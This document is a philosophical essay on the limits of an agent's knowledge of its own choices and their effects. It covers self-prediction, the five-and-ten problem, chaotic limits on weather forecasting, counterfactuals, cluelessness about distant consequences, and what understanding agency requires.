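| Store a complete copy of its own current state alongside other information, if that state cannot be compressed | Know its own program, or predict a particular action |
| Give a correct yes-or-no prediction to something that will always do the opposite | Keep the prediction secret, or give a correct probability if the reaction is continuous |
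| Answer every yes-or-no question about the world correctly, including those about its own answers | Answer questions whose correct answers do not depend on its own in this way |
| Predict every decision, by one general method, before the decider could make it | Use shortcuts for deciders with regular habits |

These limits do not affect most of what an agent knows about its influence on its environment. For example, someone who does not yet know whether they will water a plant can still know what will happen to it in either case.

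### Must a decider be ignorant?

An agent that is certain about what it will do can have trouble evaluating the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero. The usual formula for the expected result of taking the ten then requires dividing zero by zero.

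An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the five would bring more money, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the five, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which the agent can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

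The agent's mistake is to infer what one option would bring from the fact that it will choose the other. It could know what it will choose and still avoid this mistake if it kept that knowledge out of its predictions about what each option would bring. Schwarz suggests in *The Mystery of Agency* that a good engineer would design a robot in roughly this way. The robot's database would contain the likely effects of each motor command but nothing about what causes the robot to choose that command. To the robot, its choices would then seem to have no causes, although they would have causes like everything else.

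In Schwarz's example, Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by hired limousine for £2,000, and he would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. It would be absurd for him to hire it on the ground that he would then be rich, since hiring it would not make him rich. But the twins in the prisoner's dilemma reason in a similar way when each treats its own choice as evidence about the other. Jack can avoid the mistake by checking his bank balance, because hiring the limousine would then give him no new evidence about his wealth. The twins' case is harder because they have no such check. The dispute over which inferences an agent should draw from its own choice does not depend on whether the agent can foresee that choice.

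Ismael sees a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Imagine asking an oracle, "What answer is about to appear on your screen?" Whatever it displays will be correct, so it is free to display the answer whose effects it prefers. A person who asks "What will I decide?" is in the same position. The evidence does not have to settle the matter first, because deciding one way or the other makes the answer true. (Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing without observation fits this well.)

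The philosopher Isaac Levi went further, holding that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so that people cannot assign probabilities to their options while choosing between them. This seems too strong. If Lloyd had noticed his habit, he could have been almost certain of his order before he opened the menu and still have chosen the chile rellenos because he liked them. An honest official may be sure, before anyone offers her a bribe, that she will refuse it, but she still refuses it for a reason when the offer comes.

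People usually don't know what they will do while they are still deciding, because by the time they have weighed the reasons and seen where they lead, they have normally made up their minds. They can know earlier from another source, such as habit or a friend's prediction. This knowledge would prevent a decision only if they treated the matter as closed and stopped responding to reasons. Lloyd was still responding to reasons, since he would have had to look at the menu again if the restaurant had run out of chillies.

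## Can an agent know all the effects of its actions?

An agent can know what it will do without knowing all the effects. Lloyd could be almost certain that he would order the chile rellenos, but not of everything that would follow from his order. It might have used up the last of the chillies and disappointed a later customer. Some obstacles to knowing such effects are practical, and better instruments or more time would remove them. Others are obstacles of principle and would remain for any agent that is part of the world it acts on.

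### Effects that never reach the senses

Someone who leaves a glass bottle on a beach may never find out that a child cut a foot on it. This obstacle is mostly practical, because the person could have stayed to watch. They could also have predicted the accident, just as people who post a letter know roughly when it will arrive. An agent can therefore know about influence it never senses, which empowerment leaves out. However, the agent needs a world model to predict that influence, and it cannot check whether the prediction came true.

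Even an agent with better senses could not know all the effects of its actions. Some effects occur only after the agent has ceased to exist, and others move away too fast to follow. If someone shines a torch at the night sky, nothing can overtake the light, so they will learn what it hits only if something comes back. Monitoring also has effects. A camera on a beach might scare off birds, so an agent that tried to monitor everything would keep adding to what it had to monitor.

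### How small errors grow

Prediction can replace sensing only while the predictions are reliable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formulas. Leaving out a constant, an error that starts at ε has grown to about εe<sup>λ*t*</sup> after time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches δ, it is useful for a time

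*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Weather is the best-known example. According to Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, the idea that forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks comes from a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, which makes λ about 0.14 per day. Suppose that a forecast becomes useless when its temperatures are wrong by 8 degrees:

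| Error at the start | Doublings needed to reach 8 degrees | Useful forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 degree | 3 | 15 days |
| 0.1 degrees | 6.3 | 32 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 9.6 | 48 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 13 | 65 days |

Measuring the temperature a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast only about four times as long. Still, the formula sets no limit on the forecast's length, so this kind of chaos is a very large practical obstacle.

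The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Small disturbances, such as those in a thundercloud, grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose that halving the initial error gains five days, halving it again gains two and a half, and so on. The total gain would never exceed ten days, so a 15-day forecast could never be extended beyond 25 days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it would limit prediction in principle.

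Simulations support this view. Weather forecasts for the middle latitudes are now useful for about ten days. If errors doubled every five days, reducing the initial error tenfold would add more than two weeks. But a 2019 study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that such a reduction would extend useful forecasts only to about 15 days. In other simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

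Vonich and Hakim challenge these limits. They took forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, an AI weather model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have made each one most accurate. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The new starting conditions may also have partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since using them in a second model reduced its error by at most 21%. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that AI weather models generally fail to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. It is therefore still unclear whether the two-week limit is one of principle.

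Chaos magnifies the effects of actions just as it magnifies errors. If someone waves a hand, the weather will slowly diverge from what it would have been otherwise, until the two are no more alike than the weather in two different years. So a person can know that their action will change the weather without knowing how.

### The alternative that nobody observes

To know what difference its action made, an agent needs to know what would have happened otherwise, which even a complete record of what followed the action would not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes theories that explain causal claims by statements of the form "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred". Someone who takes a painkiller and feels better an hour later cannot observe how they would have felt without it.

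By repeating an action, an agent can estimate the action's average effect, but not always how many outcomes the action caused. In the earlier example, the mouse's light comes on 80% of the time when it presses a lever and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the mouse presses the lever 100 times and the light comes on 80 times, the light would have come on about 30 times without the presses. If a press never prevents the light, all 30 are among the 80, and the mouse caused the other 50. But a press might sometimes prevent the light, and this could have happened all 20 times the light stayed off. In that case, only 10 of the 80 lights would have come on anyway, and the mouse caused 70. The mouse could therefore have caused anywhere from 50 to 70 of the lights, and no amount of pressing and waiting would narrow this range.

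An observer outside the mouse's world might be able to learn more about the effects of the mouse's actions than the mouse can. If the mouse were a program in a simulated room, an experimenter could restore the room to its exact state before a press, run it again without the press, and compare the two runs. The mouse could not make this comparison itself, because restoring the room would erase its memory of the first run.

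Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is often no fact to know about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If coin tosses are a matter of chance, Hájek thinks it is false that the next coin tossed at the pub would have landed heads if you had gone there, and also false that it would have landed tails. Determinism does not solve the problem, because "if you had gone to the pub" leaves open the exact millisecond of your arrival, and different milliseconds could lead to very different histories. We could specify the millisecond, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next.

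Some philosophers disagree with Hájek and hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody could discover it. His view is more plausible for coin tosses and distant history than for immediate effects. If you had gone to the pub, you would not have been at the crossing, whichever millisecond you arrived. On his view, agents can still influence chances. Even if there is no fact about how a coin would have landed, someone who swaps a fair coin for a biased one can know that this changes the chance of heads.

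### When two people each do enough

Anna and Ben each pour a bucket of water on a campfire at the same moment, and either bucket alone would have put it out. The fire would still have gone out without Anna's bucket, so she seems to have made no difference. The same is true of Ben, yet together they put out the fire.

Now suppose the fire is bigger and takes both buckets to put out. It would have kept burning without Anna's bucket, so her individual effect is one extinguished fire, and the same is true of Ben. Their individual effects add up to two extinguished fires, although there was only one fire, whereas in the first case they added up to zero.

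Part of the obstacle is practical, since Anna may not have noticed Ben. But even if she knew everything about the water, the fire and Ben's bucket, she would still have to decide whether her influence is the difference she made given what Ben did, the difference she would have made without him, or a share of what they did together. She cannot settle this by learning more about the fire. Like drawing a system's boundary, this choice comes before the measurement. Few large effects have only one cause, so most agents would face the same choice if they tried to list everything they had brought about.

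### Lenman on distant effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about the distant effects of our actions. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would not have existed without Richard's moment of compassion.

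Richard is less unusual than he seems. A family tree going back a hundred generations has 2<sup>100</sup> places, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must appear many times. Shiller concludes that Hitler was a descendant of most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century.

MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out Lenman's argument that we cannot foresee most of the effects of our actions. Actions that affect who is born typically have vast and unforeseeable effects, because each new person affects who else is born. Many important actions, such as killing someone, affect who is born. Many trivial ones lead to actions that do, since a delay of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. The effects we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman used this to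 attack consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, but one can accept his point about our ignorance without taking a side on consequentialism.

### Greaves on unknown effects that cancel out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), a reply to Lenman, Hilary Greaves accepts that we cannot know which of two actions will actually have the better consequences. She rejects two common reasons for thinking otherwise, one of which is that effects fade like ripples on a pond. Effects don't fade, because a changed birth leads to more changed births in every later generation.

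The other is that good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves replies with a random walk. Suppose each unforeseen effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability. After 100 effects, the total is on average about 8 units away from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80 units away. The good and bad effects partly cancel, but the average remainder keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than a foreseeable benefit of, say, 5 units.

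Yet many unknown effects cancel *in expectation*, meaning when we weight each possibility by its probability. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they don't affect which action we should expect to turn out better. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness.

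This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if it is unrestricted. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, applying the principle to "red or not red" gives red a probability of one half, but applying it to "red, blue, green or yellow" gives one quarter. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, because we should surely give heads a probability of one half when we know nothing about a coin.

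In cases of "complex" cluelessness, the unknown effects do not cancel out, even in expectation. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save young children's lives. But saving lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against the view that a larger population would be harmful. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to give them equal weight.

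This reply concedes almost everything to Lenman about what agents know of their influence. Knowing that unknown effects cancel in expectation is like knowing that a bet on a coin is fair, which helps someone decide whether to bet but not predict how the coin will land. In the complex cases, people do not know even the expected result, though they can still know a near effect, such as that a net keeps mosquitoes off a child.

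### Does chance make distant effects smaller?

Shiller thinks Lenman exaggerates how much unknown influence our actions have. If the world contains genuine chance, an action only changes the probabilities of later events, and these changes may fade. Imagine two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin replaces it. If we start with the coin that favours heads, the chance of heads is 98% on the first toss, 83% on the tenth, 56% on the fiftieth and just under 51% on the hundredth, so the choice of first coin eventually makes almost no difference.

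Similarly, Hitler would not have existed if Richard had not spared Angie, but sparing her may hardly have changed the chance that *some* genocidal dictator would rise to power in the twentieth century. Shiller's argument is persuasive for actions with no lasting tendency in one direction, which probably includes most everyday ones. It does not apply in a deterministic world, and nobody knows whether ours is one. It also concerns only broad features of history, and which particular people exist would still depend on what Richard did.

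The distinction between *sensitive* and *insensitive* causes helps to explain which effects an agent can know. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) uses a light switch as an example of an insensitive cause. The switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather or people's moods, as long as there is power and the bulb works. If helping an old lady delays the traffic so that two strangers meet and have a child, the help is a sensitive cause of the birth, because it led to the birth only given that countless other things happened exactly as they did. An agent can learn what a switch does because the effect recurs in many different circumstances, but it cannot learn the connection between helping and the birth this way, because those circumstances will never recur.

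### How much understanding does an agent need?

In Davidson's example, a person who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler is clearly an agent. If agency required fully understanding one's influence, this person would not be an agent, and neither would anything else, since no agent can completely predict even its own actions. The four-part definition avoids this result because it requires only that an agent *can* influence its environment. Anyone who thinks an agent must have some understanding of its influence needs a requirement weaker than full understanding.

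One candidate requirement for agency is a partial model of near effects, an internal representation that correctly predicts some of what the system's actions will do. "Near" should mean that an effect depends little on circumstances, not that it happens soon. Few people can predict how a tossed coin will land seconds later, but someone who carves their name in granite can be fairly sure it will still be there in fifty years.

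A partial model is not always worse than a more detailed one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model. Forecasts from the version that predicts 24 hours at a time remained useful for 9.3 days, while those from the version that predicts one hour at a time remained useful for only 2.0 days. They argue that the longer steps leave out fast, small-scale changes through which errors grow. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so the build-up of errors from step to step may explain part of the gap. An agent may likewise predict its main effects better by ignoring many details.

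The other candidate is sensitivity to feedback, which means only that the results of a system's actions affect what it senses, and that this affects what it does next. It requires no prediction. The two requirements admit different things:

| System | Is it sensitive to feedback? | Does it have a partial model of its effects? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person turning on a light | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner that plans routes on a map | Yes | Yes, of where its movements will take it |
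| Fruit fly | Yes | Arguably, of how its view will shift when it turns |
| *E. coli* | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Cruise control | Yes | No, it tracks the pull of the hill but not what the engine will do |
| Lamp on a timer | No | No |
| Space probe that calculates one engine burn and never checks the result | No | Yes |

A system can have a partial model of its effects without being sensitive to feedback, as with the space probe, which cannot correct a mistake. *E. coli*, by contrast, can repeatedly correct its course without representing what its swimming does.

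Sensitivity to feedback is hardly a form of understanding, since a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater still responds to feedback while making a cold room colder. The causal test for agents excludes the thermostat but includes the mouse. Requiring a partial model also excludes the thermostat, but it excludes bacteria too, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a bacterium swimming towards food is acting.

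The requirement that an agent have a model of its actions' effects also needs a minimum. A fruit fly may predict only how the scene will move across its eyes when it turns, while a person can predict the effects of thousands of different actions. If the fly's one prediction is enough, something can be an agent with very little understanding, but if it isn't, there is no obvious point between the fly and the person at which to set the minimum.
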